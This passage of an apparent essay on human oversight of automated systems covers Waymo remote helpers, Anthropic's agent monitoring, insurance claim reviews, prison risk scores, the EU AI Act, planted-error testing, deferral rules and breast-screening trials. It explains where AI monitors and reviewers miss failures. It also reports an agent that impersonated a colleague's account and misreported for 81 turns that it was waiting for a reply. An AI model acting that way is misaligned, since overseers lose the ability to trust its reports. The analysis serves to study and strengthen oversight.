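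Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in such requests. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for help less often. This shortens the queue by removing a human check, which matters little if the agents nearly always confirmed what the car was about to do, but may matter a lot if they often stopped a mistake. None of the seven driverless-car companies that answered an inquiry by Senator Ed Markey disclosed how often remote staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reported that the engineer Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued after the outage that regulators should control how companies use remote assistance.

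### Thirty thousand agents

Software agents can outnumber their overseers by far more than Waymo's cars do. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to company figures in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. They made more than a billion decisions that month. Spending three seconds reviewing each one would have taken over 830,000 hours, a month of full-time work for more than 5,000 people.

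Anthropic uses software for nearly all of this checking. An automated monitor screens every action before it takes effect and blocked about one in 47,000 in August. A separate system examines the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. A reviewer can give proper attention to 50 transcripts a week, but the arrangement depends on the software's ranking, because the reviewer never sees a serious case that is ranked too low. Anthropic's published figures do not include the number of serious cases missed this way.

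Anthropic's programmers face a similar shortage of time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human code review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of the code. A company in that position can wait for its reviewers, hire more, or ask them to work faster, which is the only option that doesn't immediately add delay or expense.

### Permission to disagree

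Enough time does not help a reviewer who lacks the power to change the outcome. Waymo's remote agents give advice, which the car's software can use or reject. This may well be sensible, since the car has a better view of the road than someone watching by video from another continent, but it means the agent cannot always overrule the car.

Gaube and colleagues say that to be able to intervene, a person needs both formal authority and the willingness to use it. Intervening must also not take too much effort, cost too much money or do too much damage to the person's reputation. They warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting a system's output quickly. Two American health insurers are examples.

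In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the insurer Cigna used software to compare the tests on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and pick out claims that did not match. A company physician then signed the denials. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's physicians denied more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna replied that the procedure sped up payment for routine tests and did not deny anyone care, because the patients had already had the tests. But 1.2 seconds is too short to open a patient's file, so a physician's signature on such a denial shows little more than that a physician was present.

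Review time is useful evidence mainly when it is this short, because a reviewer who spends ten minutes on a file may still look in the wrong place, as many of the programmers who missed silent defects did.

At UnitedHealth, the pressure was on what employees decided as well as how long they took. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that a subsidiary used an algorithm to predict how long elderly patients would need in rehabilitation. Managers set employees a target of keeping actual stays within 1% of the prediction, which is less than five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days. UnitedHealth said that the algorithm only guided its staff and did not decide coverage. But such a narrow target leaves employees almost no room to act on what they know about a patient.

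### What a low override rate can mean

Prison staff in Catalonia have used a program called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend or become violent. Staff enter information about the prisoner and can change the program's risk rating if they disagree with it. The ratings inform decisions about leave and parole. According to published figures, staff changed only about 3% of the ratings.

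Like the approval rates for AI coding agents, such a low figure can't show whether officials rubber-stamp the output or the program is good, because it mixes two kinds of change. If p is the share of ratings that are wrong, h the share of wrong ratings that staff change and f the share of correct ratings that they change, then:

override rate = p × h + (1 − p) × f

The table shows three imaginary prison services that all change 3.2% of their ratings.

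| Ratings that are wrong | Wrong ratings changed | Correct ratings changed | Wrong ratings left per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 0.2% | 0 |
| 20% | 12% | 1% | 176 |
| 20% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 194 |

Staff find every error in the top row and do no better than random choice in the bottom row. To tell these services apart, an auditor would need to know which ratings were wrong, and this is hard to find out in a prison. If someone stays in prison because of a high rating, nobody learns what that person would have done outside.

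The override rate can also miss disagreement. Staff who think a rating will come out too high can answer a borderline question more leniently, so that the program produces the rating they wanted and the records show no override.

Fear of blame can also reduce overrides, mostly in one direction. An official who lowers a prisoner's risk rating may be blamed if the prisoner commits a serious crime after release, but one who leaves a mistaken high rating in place is much less likely to hear about the error. Even if both errors did equal harm, the official would have a good reason to correct only the ratings that seem too low.

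An audit of Michigan's benefit-fraud program MIDAS found that 93% of unreviewed accusations and 44% of reviewed ones were wrong. The 44% is the share of errors among the accusations that remained after review, not the share of errors that reviewers missed.

Suppose the program sent the reviewers 1,000 cases of the same quality as the others, so that 930 accusations were false and 70 true. If the reviewers upheld all 70 true accusations and 44% of everything they upheld was wrong, they must have upheld 55 false ones and stopped the other 94%. Now suppose they received an easier mix of 500 false and 500 true accusations. If they again upheld all the true ones and 44% of what they upheld was wrong, they must have upheld 393 false accusations and stopped only 21%.

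The audit's two percentages are consistent with both explanations. To choose between them, an auditor would also need to know how many accusations the reviewers rejected. In either case, the state accused many innocent people after a person had looked at their cases, so human review was no substitute for fixing the program.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people can be blamed for the failures of automated systems they barely control. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her main cases were Three Mile Island and Air France 447, where operators had received misleading information. The Tempe crash raised the same concern when prosecutors charged the Uber operator but not the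 company.

A collision at sea shows how a crew and the organisation behind it can share the blame. Early on 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain was approaching Singapore through crowded waters. The captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to control both course and speed, and ordered a second sailor to take over the throttles. While using the ship's touchscreen controls to move the throttles to the second sailor's station, the crew moved the steering there too without realising it, and the helmsman reported that he could no longer steer.

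The crew then tried to slow down. The controls for the two propellers were not linked, so at first only one propeller slowed, which made the ship turn more sharply to the left. About three minutes after the helmsman's report, the destroyer collided with the tanker Alnic MC, and ten sailors died. The steering had worked throughout, but the crew did not find out in time which station controlled it.

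The captain and a chief petty officer responsible for training sailors on the steering system both pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. The NTSB's 2019 report placed more of the responsibility on the Navy, naming as the probable cause its lack of effective oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. The report also criticised the backup mode the crew was using, which let sailors at one station take over the steering without the agreement of those at the other. Some of the sailors on watch had come from a cruiser with a different steering system. The Navy later decided to put physical throttles back on its destroyers.

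The case only partly fits Elish's idea. The captain made mistakes, including having too few experienced people on the bridge in such busy waters. The Navy also dismissed the admiral in charge of the region's fleet, so the people nearest the controls were not the only ones blamed. The steering system made no decisions for the crew, so the accident is evidence about confusing controls more than about automation. It does support Elish's narrower point that punishing operators leaves the cause of their confusion in place, since a new crew with the same touchscreens and training could have made the same mistake.

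MIDAS is a counterexample. The people it wrongly accused sued the state, and in 2022 Michigan agreed to a $20 million settlement. Victims have less reason to blame a clerk when they can identify an organisation and sue it.

### When responsibility helps

Holding people accountable can make them more careful. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simulated flight with an automated aid. Students who expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events that the aid failed to report, and followed fewer of its wrong instructions, than students who did not expect to justify anything. Accountability for other parts of the task did not have this benefit. In an earlier study by Mosier and colleagues, professional pilots who felt personally accountable for how they worked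 with the automation were more likely to double-check it, but accountability imposed by the experimenters made no clear difference.

Both results concern people who had the information and the time to check. Making Cigna's physicians personally liable for wrong denials would not have enabled them to read 300,000 files in 100 hours. Liability might have led them to refuse the work, which would have been useful, but only if they could refuse without losing their jobs. The effect also depends on what reviewers are accountable for. Reviewers who are held to account for the number of cases they close have a reason to check less.

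Fear of blame can also lead people to defer to the system. Physicians who make a mistake by following a system's advice can cite that advice in their defence, which they can't do if they overruled it. To encourage justified overrides, an employer would have to judge decisions to follow or overrule the system by what the person could have known at the time.

Chiodo and colleagues see a conflict between assigning responsibility and explaining how a system reached its result. The more a person shapes the process, the harder it is to reconstruct. They want the law to consider how much influence the person had, so that courts do not scapegoat someone who could not realistically have prevented the harm.

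### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, credit, policing, public benefits and medical devices. It requires providers, meaning the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

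- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe state

For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border authorities.

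The EU AI Act places the duties of human oversight on organisations. A provider must build the means of oversight into the system or tell its customers what to set up. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 does not itself make the overseer liable for missing an error, which reduces the danger of a "moral crumple zone", where a person takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. An employer or a prosecutor may still blame the overseer under other rules.

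The requirements were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers much of what people need to act as a fail-safe, including the authority to override the system. But it sets no minimum review time, maximum caseload or required rate of detection. A company could give its reviewers a stop button, a course on automation bias and 1,000 cases a day, and then argue that it had complied. A regulator could answer that nobody can oversee a system effectively at that pace, or that the reviewers lack the necessary support. The courts have not yet decided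 what counts as effective oversight or necessary support.

Of the five requirements in Article 14, the one about automation bias is the weakest if a company meets it only with a warning. Even a 20-hour course in AI literacy did not protect physicians from a language model's wrong advice. Chiodo and colleagues add that Article 14 only partly allows for the different ways a person can be involved.

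### Green's case against oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green sorted 41 policies from various countries into three groups. The first group restricts decisions made solely by a machine, as Article 22 of the EU's data protection law does. The second emphasises that officials can depart from the algorithm's advice. The third requires human input to be "meaningful".

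Green's main objection is that people mostly can't do what these policies ask. They follow wrong advice, and when they overrule an algorithm they often make the decision worse. Alex Albright's study of bail hearings in Kentucky illustrates the second problem. A new law recommended release without payment for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, but judges could override the recommendation. They did so more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants, which widened a racial gap.

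He also objects that oversight policies make bad algorithms easier to adopt. An agency that would have trouble defending an unreliable program can promise that an official will make the final decision. The promise reassures the public and lets both the agency and the vendor shift responsibility to that official. This objection holds even if reviewers catch a fair share of errors, as long as the public believes they catch nearly all.

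Most current policies let an agency count a human reviewer as a safeguard without showing that the reviewer catches errors. Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency that wanted to use an algorithm would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and could reject it.

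Green's rule would have required Michigan to test MIDAS and its reviewers on a sample of cases before accusing anyone. A few hundred cases would have revealed an error rate near 93%. Rare failures are much harder to test for. If a system fails once in 10,000 cases, an agency needs about a million to observe 100 failures, unless it stages them. A strict reading of the rule could therefore block systems whose human backup works but can't be shown to work. It could also leave decisions with unaided officials who make more mistakes than the algorithm would.

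Green's claim about human ability is stronger than the evidence now supports. The programmers who fixed 39% of silent defects and the very experienced radiologists who resisted an AI's false marks show that some people can provide useful oversight in some tasks. But their results also support his demand for evidence, since nobody could have predicted them from a rule requiring a person to be present.

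### Conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue that oversight is effective when the overseer has sufficient causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to knowledge about the situation, enough self-control to carry out their decisions, and intentions that fit the role.

The conditions help identify what goes wrong in a particular organisation, and fixing one does little when another is missing. Cigna's physicians could reject a denial but had no time to learn anything about the claim, so they had causal power without knowledge. Tiredness undermines self-control. An employee with a 1% target may know the patient well and have the formal right to disagree, but the target gives them an incentive to want the wrong thing.

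According to Gaube and colleagues, people monitoring a system need relevant information that they can notice and interpret correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill and willingness, and the intervention must be feasible at that moment. In San Francisco, confirming that a car could proceed was simple, but there were too many requests to answer promptly.

They also divide oversight into layers that work at different speeds. A radiologist who corrects one patient's report works in real time. A developer who reviews results over weeks may find that the model has become less accurate, and a compliance officer may order the hospital to have it retrained. The slower layers matter for errors that are hard to recognise one at a time. A clerk in Michigan who saw a single accusation could hardly have known that most of the program's accusations were false, but someone who followed the results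 of appeals for a few months could have noticed. The slower layers can stop an error from reaching thousands more people, though they cannot undo the harm already done.

Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template that organisations can fill in, and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down who was responsible for what showed that two people were officially overseeing the system and that each might leave the job to the other. These exercises tested whether people could apply the template and found it useful. They did not test whether organisations that used it caught more errors, so an organisation could meet every condition on paper and still fail Green's test.

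Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time human oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents. An organisation with 30,000 agents would then have to rely on automated monitors and on people who review samples and trends. Green's burden of proof would require the organisation to have evidence that this combination catches serious failures before counting the people as a safeguard.

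## Which arrangements make the backstop work better

To prove that its human backstop works, an organisation would need to know at which step failures get past the person. Most remedies fix only one step. A rest break, for example, helps a tired inspector but not a physician who has 1.2 seconds per claim. Researchers have tested few of these remedies outside the laboratory.

### Breaks, rotation and a spell of manual work

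Mackworth's participants recovered completely after a half-hour break, so breaks are the obvious remedy for declining attention. Yet few recent studies have tested them. Prendez reviewed 52 studies published within ten years and found 18 strategies for sustaining attention. Seven studies tested exercise and seven tested electrical brain stimulation, but only two tested breaks. One used 45-second video breaks. In the other, 160 people took Mackworth's clock test, and the researchers tried both a rest and a switch to a demanding visual task.

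The review can't show how often any strategy works, because Prendez left out studies that found no significant effect. Although about 71% of the studies took place in laboratories, Prendez rates sleep and breaks among the measures that workplaces could most easily keep up.

If a post must be staffed continuously, two people can rotate every half-hour so that neither watches long enough to reach the later part of the decline. But this doubles the staff for each post, and in Mackworth's experiment the drop after the first half-hour was only about 10%. The person coming on duty also needs time to catch up. Bainbridge's plant operators allowed 15 to 30 minutes for this, so they could spend an entire half-hour turn catching up. Rotation therefore suits work where each case can be judged separately, such as checking X-rays of bags, better than work that requires knowing what happened earlier.

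Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who oversee AI agents and training them to recognise fatigue, but they don't test either measure. But they also say that an overseer has to keep track of the agent's goal, plan and earlier actions, and a replacement would have to reconstruct all of that.

Cameras that monitor drivers address attention more directly, but they measure only where the eyes point. In San Antonio, a forward glance of 0.2 seconds reset the timer. Software could instead add up the time a driver has looked away over roughly the past ten seconds, so a brief glance forward wouldn't erase the record. This would also produce more alerts for drivers who are checking their mirrors. Crash investigations can't show how much such cameras help, because they don't include drivers who looked up in time after an alert.

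Temporarily returning the task to the person has better experimental support. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people supervise an automated routine that checked a simulated aircraft's engines. For the first 40 minutes, every group caught few of the routine's failures. One group then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes. In another group, only participants who had been monitoring poorly did so. The control groups kept the task automated throughout. After the automation resumed, both groups with a manual period detected significantly more failures.

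Ten minutes of manual work may have reminded people what a fault looks like, or it may have broken the monotony. The control groups had no comparable interruption, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. If monotony was the problem, another interruption, such as a phone call, might work as well. The method also requires a person who can do the job by hand, so it could be used with a driver, who can steer for ten minutes in every hour, but not with someone overseeing 30,000 software agents.

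An employer who wants to return the task only to people who are monitoring poorly has to identify them first. When real failures are rare, the only practical way to do that is to stage failures and see who misses them.

### Planting known errors

Airports stage failures with *threat image projection*, software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags. After the screener responds, the software shows that the weapon was fake and records whether the screener caught it.

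The planted weapons make targets more common, which should make screeners more willing to report them. The formula for the best threshold indicates how large the effect could be. Suppose an observer with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, and real failures occur in 1 in 10,000 cases.

| Share of cases with a failure, including planted ones | Best threshold (c) | Failures caught | False alarms per 10,000 sound cases |
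|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (none planted) | 4.6 | 0.02% | 0 |
| 1% | 2.3 | 10% | 5 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 46% | 179 |

Real people don't set their thresholds by formula, so only the direction of the effect is reliable. That direction matches what Wolfe's team found using bursts of frequent targets. Planting errors changes how readily people report a failure, but there is little reason to expect it to improve their ability to see one.

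Employers can also use planted errors to estimate a reviewer's detection rate. If a reviewer catches 35 of 50 planted errors, the estimate is 70%, give or take 13 percentage points with 95% confidence. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes about 320 planted errors. Without planted errors, an employer whose system fails once in 10,000 cases would have to wait through about half a million cases for the first 50 failures, and would never learn about the ones that everyone missed. Anthropic used the same method when it planted dangerous commands among its testers' permission prompts.

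Reviewers who catch planted errors may still miss real ones. They may learn to recognise the planted errors by some flaw in the image. Planted errors also cover only failures that someone has already thought of, which excludes the strangest edge cases. If an employer rewards reviewers only for catching planted errors, they will report everything, so false alarms have to count against them.

Planted test items don't suit some kinds of work, because a missed item must do no harm. That is easy to arrange with a command that can't run or a gun that exists only on a screen, but nobody can safely plant a stationary car on a motorway.

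### Sending doubtful cases to a person

Deferral makes failures more common in the reviewer's queue without inventing any, because the system hands over only the cases it is unsure about. Chow's rule, named after the computer scientist C. K. Chow, gives the point at which a system should do so. Suppose the system assigns a probability to each possible answer, and p is the highest of these. If the system gives that answer, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p. Set the cost of an error at 1 and the cost of a deferral at c. Deferring is cheaper when c is less than 1 − p, so the system should:

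defer if p < 1 − c

If an error costs $5,000 and a review costs $50, then c, the ratio of review cost to error cost, is 0.01, and the system should keep only the cases in which it is at least 99% sure and defer the rest. This assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer errs on 10% of the deferred cases, the cost of deferral rises by 0.10 and the threshold drops to 89%. The system should then keep a case in which it is 95% sure, because the reviewer would be right only 90% of the time.

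Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases and makes 100 errors. It defers 500 of the cases to reviewers, who catch 80% of the 60 errors among them.

| | Cases | Errors | Caught | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred to a person | 500 | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Kept by the system | 9,500 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 48 | 52 |

This is a good use of the reviewers' time. If they had examined 500 random cases, they would have seen only about five errors. Errors also make up 12% of their queue instead of 1%, so the reviewers should be less prone to the prevalence effect. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers missed 19% of tools when 10% of the pictures contained one, so a catch rate of 80% is plausible.

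Even perfect reviewers could not have caught 40 of the 52 remaining errors, because the system was wrong but confident and never deferred those cases to a person. These errors are also hard to find afterwards. An auditor who checked a random 500 of the 9,500 undeferred cases would expect to find about two errors, and would have about an 11% chance of finding none.

Chow's rule relies on the system's probabilities being *calibrated*, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. A developer can check this on familiar cases, but the result is weak evidence of calibration on edge cases. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that a common type of neural network can become almost certain of its answers on inputs far from everything in its training data.

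Some developers add separate detectors for unfamiliar inputs. One method measures how far a new case lies from the training examples. Another trains several models and treats disagreement between them as a warning. Either method can miss a case that looks ordinary by its measure but differs from the training examples in an important way. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on small photographs of animals and vehicles and found that the models assigned higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to new pictures of animals and vehicles.

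When unfamiliar cases are rare, most of the cases a detector flags will also be false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 cases are unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of them along with 5% of the familiar ones. It flags about 509 cases, only one in 54 of which is unfamiliar. Those would fill the reviewers' whole queue in the example above. The system may also get an unfamiliar case right, and a familiar-looking case may be dangerous. The Ford in San Antonio passed stationary objects all the time, so its software might not have classified a stopped car as unusual.

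### When to check an AI agent

An agent working through a long task can go wrong many steps before anyone sees the result, so the timing of a review matters as well as the choice of cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced where the errors began in 95 failed runs of multi-agent AI systems. Half of the errors occurred in the first 18% of the run. The median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run.

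In one example, an agent needed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A reviewer who read those turns would have seen only an agent waiting for a reply, unless they also checked who the message was sent to.

In 72% of the failed runs, evidence contradicted the agents' mistaken belief before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error. Wang and colleagues conclude that independent judges who read the neglected evidence could have addressed many of the faults. Fixing the requirements at the start and rechecking the agents' beliefs against the outside world could also have addressed many. Returning the agent to an earlier state would have been enough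 in only 35 runs. It often fell short because the fault lay in a plan that the agent would have followed again.

These results support a check early in a run, though half of the faults would still arise after the first fifth. They don't establish how much review an agent needs. All the runs had failed, and successful runs may also contain many apparent contradictions, so the number of false alarms a reviewer would face is unknown. An AI model also annotated the runs and, without testing any checks, judged which ones could have caught a fault.

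Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in "strategic points of friction", where the user has to stop and think. They also want displays that help an overseer catch up with what the agent has done. An experiment with planted errors could test whether people would examine a few well-placed prompts more carefully than a stream of routine ones.

### Combining readers in breast screening

The Swedish breast screening trial mentioned earlier, MASAI, is among the best evidence that people and AI can work well together. They do so partly because they miss different cancers. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites earlier studies of the same software. In those studies, the software gave its highest risk score to 45% of *interval cancers*, which are found between screening rounds after a normal result, and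 a lower score to 10% to 13% of the cancers that screening had found.

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software first scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious spots. The radiologists knew the risk score from the start but saw the marks only after a first look at the images. They made the final decision.

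An interim analysis of about 40,000 women in the AI group shows how strongly the scores concentrated the cancers.

| Risk score | Examinations | Radiologists per examination | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

Lång and colleagues used the prevalence effect deliberately. They expected radiologists who knew an image's risk score to be less willing to flag low-risk images, which would reduce false alarms, and more willing to flag high-risk ones, which would reduce misses.

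The full results come from two later papers. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported detection and workload in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) followed the women for two years and reported the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
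|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases". There were 11 fewer, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

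The AI group also had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers may have been growing too slowly to cause trouble for years, if ever, yet they count as successes in the share found at screening (338 of 420 in the AI group). If the software mostly finds dangerous cancers earlier, radiologists should find fewer of them in later rounds.

Radiologists in the MASAI trial had much better conditions for catching errors than a person watching an automated system. A radiologist examined every mammogram, and the image stayed on the screen until they had decided. Most of the 16 radiologists read at least 5,000 examinations a year, so they stayed in practice. Cancer registries later revealed many of the cancers that screening had missed, whereas a missed silent error often leaves no record.

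The trial also did not test what happens when the software breaks down. If the software gives a cancer a score of 3, the image goes to a single radiologist who has just been told it is low-risk, and people tend to miss things in that situation. The overall rate of interval cancers is reassuring on average, but it does not show how often that radiologist missed a visible cancer. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely too heavily on the software.

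Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the readers more independent. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had found anything suspicious. Dembrower and colleagues found this superior to conventional reading.

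Here the software is the backstop, much as Fitts and his co-authors wanted machines to monitor people. Radiologists don't see a low score, so it can't lead them to dismiss a suspicion. That may explain why independence worked here but not in the heart-sound experiment, where participants judged first but often abandoned a correct answer after seeing the AI's. The drawback is that two radiologists still have to read every image.

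### Making time matter less

A person no longer has to act within seconds if the system can stop in a *safe state*, where it can remain without doing harm until someone works out what is wrong. An *interlock* enforces a safe state by blocking a dangerous action unless certain conditions hold, like the switch that turns off a microwave oven when the door opens. The Therac-20, a radiation therapy machine, had independent circuits that served as interlocks.

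The four-step example from the beginning shows how much more an automatic response can achieve than extra time alone. The person in that example stopped 31% of failures. Unlimited time would raise the last probability, that of acting in time, from 0.7 to 1, but the person would still stop only 45%, because they miss, misunderstand or tolerate the rest. If an interlock stopped 90% of failures without the person, and the person stopped 31% of the remainder, together they would stop 93%. The failures that get past an interlock are probably harder than average, so the true total would be lower, but the interlock would still stop 90% by itself.

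Crootof and colleagues recommend that designers give automated systems a safe way to fail, such as stopping or returning home. They accept that failing safely may sometimes mean handing control to a person, but they think an automatic response can be safer when there is very little time. On American railways, Positive Train Control is meant to stop a train automatically before an accident. Many driverless cars can also stop by themselves if they can't continue.

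Whether stopping is safe depends on where the car stops. The Honda in San Antonio was itself stopped in a motorway lane, and Waymo's waiting taxis added to the congestion during the power cut. A car that can reach the hard shoulder or a side street is much safer than one that stops where it is, but getting there requires some working automation.

A safe state also needs something to trigger it. BlueCruise did not detect that it was failing, so a rule to stop on failure would not have helped. An interlock is most useful when it measures the danger directly, without relying on the software it guards. Volvo's emergency brake came close to meeting this description in the simulations after the Tempe crash. But any automatic stop can trigger needlessly, as Ford's engineers feared.

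An aircraft in flight cannot pull over, but its designers can limit what either the pilot or the autopilot can do. Crootof and colleagues note that pilots may be unable to override some commands that keep the aircraft within safe limits. But these protections depend on correct data, which the software on Qantas Flight 72 did not have.

When a person must take over, designers can at least make the warning clear and early. In a driving simulator, Prendez found that an emergency-style warning produced significantly faster responses than a less urgent warning of a planned takeover. But faster responses are not always safer, and when a takeover is planned, such as at the end of a mapped route, it is better to ask the driver sooner.

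### Rules for railways and nuclear plants

Some regulators already require companies to design for the limits of human operators. Crootof and colleagues offer the rules for American railways and nuclear reactors, as they stood in 2022, as models for AI.

The railway rules require designers of train control systems to allow for people's limited ability to process information and their imperfect memory. Designers must keep the operator "in the loop" for at least thirty minutes at a time, so that the operator has an active part and doesn't rely too heavily on the machine. The system must give adequate warning before the operator has to act, and timely feedback about what the automation is doing and why.

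Other provisions concern the layout of the cab. Displays should be near the controls that affect them, and controls should follow the order in which operators use them. Time-critical information goes in the centre of the field of view and less urgent information in the lower right-hand corner. Displays may use at most seven colours, and the form of a warning should match the level of risk. These rules address the step between noticing a problem and understanding it, where the sailors on the John S. McCain lost time.

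The nuclear rules are more general, and the detail is in guidelines. Since the accident at Three Mile Island, certain applicants for permission to build a reactor have had to submit a control room design that reflects the state of the art in human factors. They must also plan to improve emergency procedures and operator training. The regulator's guidelines are 563 pages long and cover displays, alarms, workstations and automation.

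The railway regulator requires training to reduce fatigue and gives guidance on fatigue management plans. American nuclear rules set a minimum number of licensed operators for each shift. Under such a minimum, a company can't remove the second person to save money, as Uber did before the Tempe crash.

Crootof and colleagues want training to teach people how much to trust a system, which is harder than teaching them to be suspicious. The captain of the John S. McCain distrusted his ship's new navigation system after repeated glitches, so he often used its backup manual mode, which switched off safeguards that might have prevented the ship's collision. Training also has to include practice. Boeing had considered simulator training for the 737 Max unnecessary, but recommended it after simulator tests showed that pilots were using the wrong procedures for emergencies with the plane's flight-control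 software.

Crootof and colleagues call these regulations successful but do not compare accident rates with and without them. They acknowledge that such costly rules may be less justified where failures don't endanger lives. Trains and reactors have trained operators, a limited set of tasks, and equipment that changes slowly. A rule about seven colours is easy to write for a train cab but much harder to adapt to an AI agent that one person uses for accounting and another for software.

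One railway requirement would transfer more easily. Companies must log hazards and record their assumptions about human performance in a form they can later compare with experience in service. A company that relied on people to approve an AI agent's commands would have to state what share of dangerous commands it expected them to refuse. Planting dangerous commands could then show whether that figure was right. If people refused only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the company would have to find another safeguard or stop the agent from running such commands.
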